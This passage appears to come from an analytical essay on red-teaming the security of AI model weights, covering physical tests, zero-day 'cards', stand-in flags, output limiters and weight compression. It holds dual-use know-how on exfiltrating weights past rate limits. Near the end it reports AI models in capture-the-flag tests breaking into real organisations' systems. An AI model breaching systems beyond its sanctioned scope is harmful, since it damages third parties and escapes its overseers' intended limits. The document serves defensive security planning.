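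The two sides disagreed about most of the important terms. The rules of engagement allowed physical attacks "during the day and evening", which the testers took to run until 6 a.m. Court officials said they had not expected anyone to test the buildings outside business hours, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). The contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff but not to force doors open or subvert alarms. Leonard thought the cutting board counted as force, while the testers say the rules permitted lockpicking. He also accused them of trying to turn off the alarm. Coalfire vehemently denied this, but the testers told Higgins they had typed in the default code and some obvious combinations to check the passcode's strength.

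KrebsOnSecurity quotes an account in which one emergency contact did not answer the phone and another said he did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. That account is hard to reconcile with the call described in the testers' filing.

The hardest question was who could consent. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reported that Leonard insisted only he could authorise such work. An outside law firm that investigated for the courts found the contract ambiguous. According to a later Associated Press (2019) report, the firm thought that the judicial system could probably manage security in the areas it oversaw, but that its authority might not extend beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. If so, the courts, as the client, perhaps could not consent to a break-in in the corridor leading to a courtroom.

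The testers sued the county and the sheriff in July 2021 for false arrest and defamation, among other things (Iowa Capital Dispatch, 2023). They settled on 21 January 2026. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a public statement by their lawyer, sets out the terms. The defendants agreed to pay $600,000, eight times the value of the original contract, and the testers agreed to release their claims and dismiss the lawsuit. The terms are not confidential, and both men are free to discuss the case. Because the case ended without a verdict, it did not decide who had the right to authorise the test.

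Some people in the industry blamed Coalfire. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, criticised companies that put their testers at risk through poor planning and "deplorable contract management". Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said the firm had not understood that the state owned some things and the county owned others. He also said the industry had no standard for handling such questions.

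### Guards, eavesdropping and borders

The Iowa testers met officers who were willing to talk, but after the arrests one state senator said the test had put both the officers and the testers at risk. A guard who finds two strangers in a dark server room may have only seconds to decide whether they are dangerous, and in some places the guard will be armed. A client can reduce the danger by warning the guards, but the test then loses surprise, as even the mock assaults at nuclear sites do.

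Eavesdropping raises a different problem because radio signals extend beyond the client's property. In *Joffe v. Google* (2013), an American appeals court allowed a lawsuit over Google's Street View cars, which had collected data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks as they drove past. The court rejected Google's argument that the wiretapping law did not protect such traffic. If Larkspur shares a building with a dentist, a tester who points an antenna at Larkspur's windows may also pick up the dentist's patient records. Larkspur can consent to interception on its own network but not on the dentist's. Hiding a microphone in a meeting room is also difficult, because California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and asking for it would reveal the test.

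Many companies keep their machines in shared data centres, where each customer has a locked cage in a common hall. Larkspur could let testers attack its cage, but they would need the operator's permission to get past the front desk, and other customers would have reason to object to strangers rehearsing a break-in beside their servers. Thieves break in without permission, and RAND cites a 2007 case in which masked men robbed a shared data centre in Chicago.

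If the data centre is abroad, the testers need permission that is valid under that country's law. Tools that are legal at home may count as burglary equipment there, and the local police may give little weight to a letter from an American executive.

### How legal risk produces milder tests

A month after the arrests, the Iowa Supreme Court banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. It also required a lawyer to review every testing contract, and told the court administrator to seek input from sheriffs and building security before approving one. The order removed the danger of another midnight arrest, but it also ruled out the kind of test that had found the unlatched door. The testers told Higgins that the alarms at three other buildings had gone off without alerting the police, a fault that is hard to discover during business hours.

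Coalfire also became more cautious. McAndrew said the firm would probably insist on informing law enforcement before future tests of public bodies, and the testers said it was considering replacing some of its riskier physical work with other services. This caution is reasonable for a firm whose staff faced up to seven years in prison over a $75,000 job. But if testers and clients keep dropping whatever might lead to an arrest, physical tests will eventually consist only of daytime visits to reception that the guards know about.

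### From the car park in The Hague

Intelligence officers run legal risks as well, but their governments can protect them from many of these. In April 2018, four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports to target the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The men parked a hire car at the hotel next door. The boot contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network, including an antenna that lay under a coat and pointed at its offices.

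Dutch officers, who had been watching the team, stopped the operation on 13 April, and the Dutch government put the four men on a plane to Russia the same day. One of the seized laptops held traces of earlier use in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, so the team apparently travelled routinely for this kind of work. The United States charged the four men that October, but Russia has not handed them over. They spent less time in custody than the Coalfire testers, who had a signed letter from the courts.

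The team never needed to enter the OPCW's building. If testers had tried its doors that week and failed to get through any of them, their report would have been accurate but irrelevant to the antenna next door.

### Through a neighbour's Wi-Fi

People sent abroad to hack risk capture, but by 2022 Russian hackers had found a way to use Wi-Fi near a target without travelling there. In November 2024 the American security firm Volexity described an attack of this kind on an organisation in Washington, D.C., that worked on Ukraine. Volexity attributed it to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with the GRU.

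The attackers guessed the passwords of some of the organisation's employees. They could not use these over the internet, because the organisation's online services also required a second proof of identity. Its office Wi-Fi required only a username and password, but the attackers were thousands of miles away. So they broke into other organisations near the office until they controlled a computer with a Wi-Fi adapter that was within range, and used it to log in to the victim's Wi-Fi.

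No client could authorise testers to repeat this, since it would mean hacking the neighbours. Larkspur could still find the weakness that made the attack work. It could give a tester an employee's password and have them try to join the office Wi-Fi from the car park. If the network let the tester in without a second proof of identity, Larkspur would know that anyone controlling a computer within range could do the same. It would not know how many of its neighbours a state could break into, but it would be safest to assume at least one.

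### TEMPEST

Computers and other electronic equipment also leak information through faint radio waves, small noises and changes in power use, all of which can depend on the data being processed. The American government calls the study of these leaks and the protection of equipment against them TEMPEST.

The problem dates to the Second World War. According to a history that the US National Security Agency declassified in 2007, an engineer at Bell Laboratories noticed that an encryption machine produced spikes on an instrument in a distant part of the lab. Army officers doubted that this mattered in practice, so Bell's engineers set up in a building across the street from an army code room, about 80 feet away. They recorded its signals for an hour and within a few hours had recovered about three-quarters of the secret text without having to break the encryption, which was sound.

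Civilian researchers have since shown similar leaks from modern computers. RAND cites work by Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2014), who extracted encryption keys from laptops by listening to the high-pitched sounds the machines made while decrypting messages. It took them less than an hour, with a mobile phone beside the laptop or a better microphone four metres away. A data centre is much noisier, and a spy would be seeking a key rather than the weights, as with the altered radio device.

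Commercial red teams seldom try to intercept emissions from equipment. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible such attacks are, even for states, so a test that found no leaks would be hard to interpret. The equipment might be safe, or a state's better receivers might detect leaks that the testers missed. Many details of the American government's emission limits are secret, so a private tester may not know what level to measure against.

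### What RAND asks for, and what a clean result supports

For SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND calls for penetration testing of physical access and facility security. It also calls for guards to search the premises frequently for intruders and meticulously for any devices left behind. Such devices can be easy to overlook; RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

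At SL4, which is meant to stop most of a state's routine operations, RAND asks for physical red-teaming and for testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. It also asks companies to ban unauthorised devices near the weights and to protect the storage system against eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". It asks for protection against more advanced signal leaks only at SL5. RAND lists the TEMPEST measures under weight storage, separately from red-teaming, so a company could pass its physical red-team exercise without anyone checking for leaking signals.

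Suppose Larkspur hires two experienced testers to try to enter its main office on five separate nights, without warning the guards, and the guards stop them every time. This is good evidence that an ordinary burglar would struggle, and some evidence that an intelligence officer with similar tools would too. But five attempts are few, though most clients buy even fewer. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next one succeeds would be about 45%.

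The result also applies only to unarmed strangers who had no help from inside. RAND rates states as far more likely than criminals to defeat electronic locks, cameras and alarms, so the same guards might do much worse against a better-equipped team. Larkspur could make the test closer to a state attack by hiring former intelligence officers as testers, though they still would not be allowed to target the neighbours.

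A building's construction is probably better evidence of security against attacks from outside its walls than a red team's failed attack. Thiergart and colleagues want rooms with radio shielding and filtered power supplies, plus shielded racks for the machines that process the most sensitive models. Engineers can test shielding directly by putting a transmitter inside the room and measuring how much of its signal gets out. They need only the owner's permission and can repeat the measurement whenever someone cuts a new hole in the wall for a cable.

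## Granting testers capabilities they do not have

Larkspur's testers are not allowed to hack its neighbours or bribe its engineers, and they cannot afford the zero-days that a state stockpiles. Larkspur can instead issue white cards, which give testers the results of attacks they cannot carry out. A white card might be the password that a bribed engineer would have sold, or a ruling that counts a firewall as breached without a real exploit. White cards are similar to umpires' rulings in war games and are the main remedy for the gap in resources between testers and states.

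### What a client can hand over

Information is usually the easiest thing to give testers. A state might spend months working out how a company's defences fit together, while testers with the design documents and source code can start looking for flaws in the first week. Working passwords, or a starting point inside the network such as an ordinary employee's laptop, let testers skip some or all of the work of breaking in.

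Granting testers a capability they lack moves their effort to later stages of the attack, where it may be more useful, but the test then gives no information about the step they skipped.

Nevo told 80,000 Hours that giving a red team a top state's actual resources becomes implausible at the highest security levels, and suggested granting it "privileges" instead. The privileges he described included passwords, information and a fixed number of zero-day cards. When the team reaches a system it cannot break, it plays a card, and the system counts as broken. His example was a team with three cards, though he gave no reason for that number.

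Under Nevo's rule for these privileges, if the team succeeds, the company can't say that an attacker without them would have failed, because it granted the privileges to represent a more capable attacker. The rule doesn't settle how much evidence of security the team's failure would provide.

### RAND's red teams and its rule on layers

At SL2, RAND asks only that an accredited outside firm review the system and carry out a penetration test. At SL3, it asks for continuous penetration testing and a well-funded, elite outside red team. This team gets the system's design and code, employee credentials to test what an insider could do, and any other access or information it requests that would let it test a different part of the system. RAND wants the team to pay special attention to the software through which people use the weights and the login system that protects that software.

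SL4 adds two tests that begin at the weights. In one, a team starts on the server that stores them and looks for ways to get information out. In the other, a program inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet, to check that the area is still isolated. Both tests grant the testers a great deal, since they start as if every defence in front of the weights had already failed.

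RAND's rule on security layers has much the same effect as zero-day cards, which its lists of red-team measures do not include. A layer counts as independent only if the company believes it would hold even if all the others failed completely. Reviewers and red teams test each layer alone, and if one fails, the whole system fails. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it expects attackers to have occasional zero-days at SL3, many at SL4 and a rapid supply of new ones at SL5.

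Under the rule, a company fails if one of its four layers is broken, even though a thief would still have to get through the other three. The extra layers are there because a state may use zero-days to break some of them. If contractors can break one without any zero-days, the company has lost part of that margin before a state has used its first exploit.

If a system has four security layers, testers can use Nevo's three cards to bypass three of them and test the fourth alone. Four such tests, each leaving a different layer in place, would satisfy RAND's rule.

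### Leg-ups in European finance

European financial regulators use a related device called a leg-up. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs the compulsory tests at large financial firms, defines it as help or information for testers who cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The firm's control team, a small group that manages the test in secret, provides the leg-up after the supervising authority agrees.

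Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers write a plan before the attack begins that lists the leg-ups they may need, who would grant each one and by what deadline.

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, says in its *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) that control teams should offer testers information before offering access. They can let testers run commands on a server to stand in for a zero-day exploit, or plug in a device for them to stand in for a recruited insider. They may not switch off security controls or give direct access to the final target. The final reports must record every leg-up so that readers can see which steps the testers did not manage themselves.

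### A test of executive email, rescoped

*Attackers Don't Follow Your Rules*, a 2022 white paper from the American security firm Mandiant, describes a client that had read about zero-days and attacks on chief executives. The client wanted a red team to target only email access, and only at the main organisation.

Mandiant proposed a different test, which would assume that a zero-day worked against whatever system the attacker chose. It suggested starting with the mail server or the remote-access server. It also argued that the likely attackers were state groups such as APT29, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. These groups would want the organisation's research more than its chief executive's email, and their easiest way in would be through a supplier or a subsidiary.

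For the first few weeks, the client's defences against phishing stopped every attempt, so a short test by email alone might have found no way in. Then a more carefully targeted message got the team onto one employee's computer, where the team found passwords in a system for sharing source code. Meanwhile, a simulated supply-chain attack produced a second set of credentials. With both sets, the team took control of the whole internal network.

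The original exercise would have ended there. Under the new objective, the team went on to the research systems, which required a temporary code as well as a password. The team showed the head of research a fake two-factor login prompt, captured the code and simulated the theft of a critical piece of data.

In Mandiant's account, the testers got in through phishing and the supply-chain simulation, not through a granted zero-day. The assumption seems to have mattered mainly because it changed what the client agreed to test. Once the client accepted that somebody would get in, it could test whether anyone would notice an intruder and whether the research would stay safe.

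### Three cards against four layers

Suppose Larkspur puts its weights behind four layers:

- The office network keeps outsiders away from the company's machines.
- The access system lets nobody run code on the weights without a colleague's approval.
- The weight server decrypts the weights only inside a protected chip.
- The limiter caps how much data can leave the building.

Larkspur hires testers for sixteen weeks, split into four runs of four weeks each. In each run, the testers play three cards and attack the remaining layer.

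| Layer left standing | What the three cards give the testers | Outcome | What the outcome shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Approval for any request, the chip's decryption key, an unlimited line out | They persuade the help desk to reset a researcher's password | This layer fails, and by RAND's rule so does the whole system. |
| Access system | A researcher's laptop, the decryption key, an unlimited line out | They never get a colleague's approval | The layer probably holds against skilled contractors with four weeks to spend. |
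| Weight server | A researcher's laptop, approval for any request, an unlimited line out | They spend three weeks learning how the chip works and get nowhere | Very little, because the chip faced only one week of real attack. |
| Limiter | A researcher's laptop, approval for any request, the decryption key | They send data out through a backup link that bypasses the limiter | Anyone who can read the decrypted weights, including a bribed engineer, could get them out. |

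Two of the four layers failed, so Larkspur can't claim to meet RAND's requirement for SL4. It would also be wrong to say that a red team stole the weights, since the testers needed three cards each time. Larkspur can accurately say that an attacker who could break the other three layers would have got past the limiter too.

Without cards, the same testers would have fooled the help desk, stopped at the access system and reported a clean result, and Larkspur would not have learned about the backup link.

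Cards can also reveal that two layers fail together. If an exploit that opens the weight server also lets the testers approve their own requests, Larkspur has only three independent layers, even if its diagrams show more.

Cards can make a test much more likely to detect flaws. Suppose each of four layers has a flaw, and testers who attack a layer for four weeks have a 30% chance of finding it. In an ordinary sixteen-week test, with four weeks for each layer, they succeed only if they find all four flaws, which happens 0.8% of the time. In the four runs with cards, they find at least one flaw 76% of the time. Suppose also that Larkspur initially saw a 70% chance that every layer was flawed and a 30% chance that none was. A clean ordinary test would leave its estimate that every layer was flawed at about 70%, while four clean runs with cards would lower it to 36%.

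However, the cards stand in for a state's abilities only on the layers that fall, so the testers must attack the remaining layer with only their own skills. If a state's specialists could find the flaws but contractors had just a 5% chance of finding each one, four clean runs would lower the estimate only from 70% to 66%.

The number of cards matters too. In the earlier example, an attacker with 50 zero-days had a 78% chance of breaking any one layer, so it would break about three of the four on average, which happens to match Nevo's three cards. But about 37% of the time it would break all four, and a three-card test can't represent that case. A fourth card would not help, because the testers would then win automatically and could learn only whether anyone noticed them. Larkspur would need more layers to reduce the risk. With eight equally strong layers, the attacker's chance of breaking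 them all falls to about 14%.

### Who chooses the cards

A company that chooses its own cards can choose harmless ones. Larkspur might offer a card for the office network, which is already known to be weak, and refuse one for the access system so that the testers never reach the limiter. European financial tests leave some room for this. According to the ECB, the firm's control team can decide what kind of leg-ups to give, although the testers propose them and the authority must agree.

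Larkspur could avoid much of the problem by dividing the decisions between different people. An outsider who knows how states operate could set the number of cards before the test, and the testers could then play them wherever they got stuck, as in Nevo's version. If Larkspur still refuses a card for some system, it should list the refusal beside the contract's other exclusions. Nevo also thinks a company needs a third-party team if it wants the result to reassure the government or the public.

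### People and hardware

Zero-day cards cover software, but a state may recruit an engineer or alter a circuit board instead. A client can write cards for these too. The employee credentials in RAND's SL3 tests already stand in for an insider. For hardware, Larkspur could treat one of its network adapters as altered by a state and let the testers read and redirect all traffic through it.

A test with these cards, like any test with an insider's account, starts after the recruitment or tampering has succeeded, so it can't measure how likely that success is. For hardware cards, somebody must also decide what the altered part can do, and an engineer who has never seen a state's implant may make it too weak.

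RAND's test starts testers at the server holding the weights, which partly avoids the need to simulate how a state would get in. If testers cannot get the weights out from there, it matters much less whether a real thief would have arrived by exploit, bribe or implant. The method of entry still matters if the state has altered the limiter itself.

### The missing noise

Real attacks leave traces that defenders may notice. An exploit may crash a server on the first attempt, and a stolen password may produce a login at a strange hour. Testers who play a card instead of carrying out a step leave no such traces, so the defenders lose a chance to catch them. Suppose defenders notice each real step 20% of the time. Over four real steps, they would notice at least one 59% of the time. If cards replace three of those steps, that falls to 20%, so the test makes the defenders look worse than they are.

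When the testers play a card on a server, they can restore some of the missing traces by running a harmless program that creates the log entries and network connections a real exploit might leave. Norges Bank describes something similar for phishing, in which a member of the control team knowingly runs the testers' program on a company computer. This simulates the employee's mistake while still giving the security software a fair chance to catch a real program. The imitation may still leave more traces than a state's best work would, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many more.

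Giving testers access can also change how defenders behave. Norges Bank warns that defenders who see a new account in a tester's real name may search for the name online and find that the tester works in IT security. They might also mistake an oddly configured account for an ordinary test account and watch it less closely, which would help the testers. The guidance recommends creating accounts through the usual process or reactivating the account of someone who has recently left.

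Pay affects how hard testers try to avoid detection. Nevo has heard organisations say that their red teams always get in but that the defenders always detect them. He objects that a team judged only on getting in has little reason to hide, so detecting it is weak evidence that the defenders would detect an attacker who does hide. He would tie the team's pay to its success. If the client fears attack by a state, success should include staying undetected.

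### Arguing the result away

Defenders who lose to a team with special privileges can blame the loss on those privileges. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Congress's auditors, found that officials had discounted some tests of American weapons as unrealistic. According to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018), some officials complained that the simulated attackers had an unfair amount of inside information, but the National Security Agency dismissed that objection as unrealistic.

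The officials were right that the testers had an advantage, since Lawfare's *Summary* of the report explains that the testers had received classified specifications of the weapons. But unlike a real advanced attacker, the testers had little time and few resources, and the specifications made up for some of that.

Nevo's rule is meant for this situation, but it is fair only if the cards are fair. If a company let its testers assume that every layer of defense had already been breached, it would learn nothing from their success, and its defenders would be right to object. Before the test, Larkspur could have its head of security sign a page that lists the cards, explains which state capability each one represents and states what the company will conclude from each outcome. Anyone who thinks a card is too generous should object then, while nobody knows who will benefit.

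If the argument starts again afterwards, Larkspur can still repair whatever the testers managed to break without a card. The backup link bypasses the limiter even if all three cards that led the testers to it were unrealistic.

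## Stand-in targets and flags in tests of model weight security

The data that Larkspur's testers sent out through the backup link did not include the weights. Clients seldom let testers take the weights, because a copy on a testing firm's laptop would be one more place to steal the model from. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy. At SL4, it also calls for barring third parties from the weights and the protected area around them. Testers therefore usually try to steal a stand-in, and their failure is good evidence about the security of the weights only if the stand-in is about as hard to steal as the weights are.

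### Flags, dummies, decoys and replicas

A planted flag is a small file, usually holding a random string, that testers bring back to prove they reached it. A dummy file is as large as the weights but contains meaningless data. A decoy model is a working model whose theft would not matter, such as an old one the company has already published. A replica environment copies the servers and settings that protect the weights but leaves out the weights.

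| Stand-in | Size | Location and copies | Monitoring | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flag | Tiny | Usually one copy, wherever the client puts it | Any access looks suspicious | None |
| Dummy file | Can match the weights | Usually one copy, perhaps beside the weights | Any access looks suspicious | None |
| Decoy model | Can match, if the client picks a large model | Can share the weights' servers, but probably has fewer copies | Similar, if real requests run through it | A few, if staff experiment with it |
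| Replica environment | Can match | Separate machines | Often weaker, since nothing there is valuable | None |

Testers who use a dummy file as the target can easily overlook the people who use the real weights every day. Under RAND's SL3 measures, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, up to 50 could work with them on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. RAND also notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. Nobody runs such software on a dummy file, so the dummy has none of the saved passwords and half-forgotten scripts that build up around a file in daily use. This makes the dummy harder to reach than the weights, so when testers fail to reach it, the company looks more secure than it is.

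Using a dummy file can also make a company seem better at detecting theft than it is. RAND's SL3 measures include honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sits on a server no employee uses and sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though many experts think honeypots are ineffective. A dummy file can become a honeypot by accident, because defenders can treat any access to it as an attack, whereas computers read the real weights all day. Catching testers who open the dummy therefore does not show that the defenders would notice a thief among thousands of legitimate requests.

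The real weights may also exist in several places. Suppose a company keeps separate copies for training, research and production, and each has an independent 20% chance of being vulnerable to theft. The chance that at least one is vulnerable is 49%. If testers attack a perfect stand-in for the production copy and prove that the production copy is secure, the chance that at least one of the other two is vulnerable is still 36%.

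### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

For SL4, RAND calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected area each year to a small share of the weights' size. It gives 5 percent as an example and says that setting the figure accurately needs more research. For a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), 5 percent is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day. Copying the whole file at that rate would take 20 years.

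A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works however the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it. Thiergart and colleagues rely on the same limit to prevent theft even when defenders don't notice the attack. They add that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

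A thief can steal a model's weights faster by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that they could make a model 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. If copying out a one-terabyte model would take 20 years, copying out the compressed 62.5-gigabyte version would take 15 months.

The experiment behind that figure used Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model whose weights take up 16 bits each. Brown and colleagues compressed them to 1.15 bits each, which is closer to 14-fold compression than 16-fold, then retrained the model on a billion tokens to repair the damage. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The loss was larger when predicting ordinary web text, where the retrained model gave the correct next token about a third less probability,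 on average, than the original had. A model with about seven billion weights, compressed to 1.5 bits each, fell much further on MMLU, from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it had only a twentieth as much retraining.

A thief can also compress the weights less if the company already stores them at 8 or 4 bits each. The table is based on the assumption that the small model's result holds for a 1-terabyte model, which nobody has shown.

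| What has to leave | Size | Time at 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 20 years |
| The file at the reported 16-fold compression | 62.5 GB | 15 months |
| The file cut from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 | 72 GB | 17 months |
| The file cut from 8 bits to 1.15 | 144 GB | Nearly 3 years |
| The file cut from 4 bits to 1.15 | 288 GB | Nearly 6 years |
| The file cut from 16 bits to 0.1 | 6.25 GB | 6 to 7 weeks |

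The last row is based on Brown and colleagues' suggestion that Llama-3-70B, a larger model, might still work after 160-fold compression. They measured how close the compressed numbers were to the originals but did not fully test whether the model still worked. Six weeks is therefore too uncertain to plan on, but it shouldn't be ruled out, because they found some evidence that larger models are easier to compress.

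RAND had already advised companies in 2024 to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size, which would cut the 20 years to two. For a copy compressed 16-fold to take 20 years to steal, Larkspur would have to lower its limit from 5% of the file's size a year to about 0.3%.

That would be hard on customers. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text-only service receives about ten pages, or 30 kilobytes, a day. A limit of 137 megabytes a day is enough for about 4,600 such users, and a limit of 0.3% for fewer than 300. Some of RAND's experts thought output limits would be incredibly useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution. Text usually compresses better than weights do, so a company that compresses its answers can serve more people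 under the same limit.

### Time to notice a slow theft

An output limit also gives defenders time to notice the theft. In Brown and colleagues' model, defenders have a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief each day. A thief who needs 15 months would escape detection 63% of the time, and one who needs 20 years less than 0.1% of the time. If the daily chance is 1%, even the 15-month theft succeeds only about 1% of the time. So when the thief can compress the weights, the chance of a successful theft depends heavily on how good the monitoring is. A test that lasts a few weeks provides little evidence of whether defenders would notice a theft that continues for more than a year.

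Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write that a theft that takes months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having. This is reassuring for a company worried about commercial rivals, but less so if a state wants a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, that is still useful in an older model.

Extra copies shorten these times. RAND allows a company to keep a copy in each of several protected areas, but describes the limit for a single area. If thieves controlled 20 areas and took a different twentieth of the file from each, they would have the whole file in a year without compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can step in. A company should therefore work out its limit for all the copies together.

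### What moving a small flag shows

A one-kilobyte flag would pass through RAND's rate limit in under a second. If testers get it out, they have shown that an intruder can read a file in that place and that some connection leads outside, but not that anyone could remove the weights, because the limiter may be working perfectly.

The testers' failure can be more informative than their success. If they start right beside the flag and cannot get even a kilobyte out, they could not have moved a terabyte by the routes they tried, so the test is strong evidence about those routes. But in many tests the team starts outside the network and never reaches the flag, so its failure provides no evidence about the limiter.

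A small flag is the right size to stand in for some assets. An encryption key, for example, is so short that no practical output limit would stop an attacker from sending it out.

A full-sized dummy has the opposite problem. Through a working limiter, testers could move less than 4 gigabytes in four weeks, so they would fail to take a 1-terabyte dummy, which would need 20 years, however skilled they were. Larkspur would learn more by measuring the rate. It could run a program inside the protected area that sends data out as fast as it can for a day, and count what arrives. A working limiter would let out no more than 137 megabytes in that time, so if 5 gigabytes arrived, Larkspur would know it had failed.

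The test data should be random. A terabyte of zeros compresses to almost nothing, so a link that compresses traffic automatically might send it out in moments and make a working limiter look broken. Unlike random data, real weights can be compressed, so Larkspur should use their compressed size to calculate how long it would take to steal them.

This measurement covers only the cables. Under Thiergart and colleagues' standard, transfers above the limit must go on encrypted physical media, so staff will sometimes legitimately carry disks out of the building. Larkspur would need a separate test for disks, such as adding an unapproved one to an approved shipment and seeing whether anyone counts them.

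### RAND's tests from inside the protected area

RAND's two SL4 tests for leaks, one automated and one manual, begin inside, so they avoid the problem of a team never reaching the target.

Some people call the automated version blue-dye testing, presumably after the dye that plumbers use to trace leaks. The program runs continuously, so if an engineer opens a connection by mistake, it can report the mistake that day, whereas an annual red team might not arrive for another eleven months. But it runs only the tests its developers thought of. If it reports nothing for a year, that amounts to one test repeated many times, which is much weaker evidence than a year of fresh attempts would be.

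The program also needs permission to run. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code on the systems that hold the weights, so Larkspur would have to sign the test program. The results would show what approved code can send out, but not whether the system would block an intruder's unapproved code. A second, unsigned program could test that.

In the manual version, people look for creative ways out and the company closes those they find. RAND's other rules make it awkward to hire outsiders for this work, because at SL4 third parties may never enter the protected area. Larkspur could use its own staff, who know the system but may share its designers' blind spots. Or it could give an outside firm a replica, and then check every setting on the replica against the real area. If engineers opened a temporary connection on the real servers and forgot to add it to the replica, the firm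 cannot find it.

The security catalogue on which Thiergart and colleagues base their standard also requires organisations to test regularly whether data can leave, but lets each organisation decide how often. Running the automated test continually is sensible. Human testers are more expensive, so Larkspur might send them in after every major change to the network.

### Choosing what counts as success

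Reaching the weights is only one of a state's possible goals. A client can set several goals, and each needs its own stand-in.

A random string stored beside the weights can stand in for them in a test of whether attackers can reach them, as long as the same people and programs can read both. A test of whether attackers can copy the weights requires the testers to move a measured amount of random data. To test whether an intruder could stay unseen, Larkspur could ask the team to keep its access for three months and count the days until someone reports the intrusion, with no credit for getting a flag out in the first hour.

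Sabotage needs yet another test. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, which means stopping attackers from altering or disabling them. RAND's 2024 report concentrates on theft. A saboteur doesn't need to send out a terabyte of data, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop a small change coming in. Larkspur could have testers alter one marked value in a decoy model and see whether its routine checks detect the change. RAND recommends frequently comparing the software around the weights with a protected master copy, and says companies could extend the method to protect the system's integrity more broadly.

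Clients have little guidance on which goals to choose. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming second among the most cost-effective improvements the field could make. Three of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such testing. Still, the high ranking suggests that experts see a gap. Without such specifications, two companies can both report that a red team "failed to reach its objective" after very different tests.

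### Know-how has no size to protect it

A company can lose much of its lead even if nobody steals its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These have roughly tripled the value of a given amount of computing power each year. A thief who steals weights gets one finished model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers and engineers to use it.

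These insights are in code, documents, slides, chat messages and people's heads, and some are very compact. Participants in a workshop for the study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A page describing such an idea, about 3 kilobytes, would pass through Larkspur's limiter in two seconds, though the page would probably already be on somebody's laptop.

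Testing whether attackers can reach a flag beside the weights therefore shows almost nothing about whether this knowledge is safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing it. Six are additions to RAND's framework, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation and learning it from former employees. They also rate the protection of insights separately from that of weights, and accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A claim that a company has "reached SL4" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two it means.

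At level 4 for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want a red-team exercise for each compartment, meaning each group of people and systems that shares a set of secrets. They also suggest planting false information to trace leaks. Larkspur could combine the two by inventing a plausible but useless training method and putting slightly different versions in the code, a design document, a slide deck and a briefing for researchers who have agreed to take part. The version the testers bring back would show where it leaked. However, researchers have no reason to discuss a useless method over lunch, so the test would probably understate how easily a real one leaks.

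### When everyone aims at the flag

A flag can narrow testers' attention just as a badly chosen objective in the contract can. There is little published evidence on how often this happens to human teams, but there is an example involving AI testers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which players hunt for a hidden string. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company's testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no real internet access. Defense One (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that in each case Claude kept working only on its assigned task, which was to find the flag. The case shows how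 completely a flag can determine what an attacker pays attention to, but it is weak evidence about human testers, because the false instructions explain much of the models' behaviour and people might have stopped to ask where they were.

Defenders can also come to focus too much on the flag. Suppose Larkspur's defenders normally notice an intruder on any given server 20% of the time. After two annual tests with the same flag, they watch its server so closely that they notice 80% of intruders there. The third test will make Larkspur look four times as alert as it is on its other servers, including those that hold the weights if the flag is on another machine. This can happen without any cheating, because defenders should fix what the last test found.

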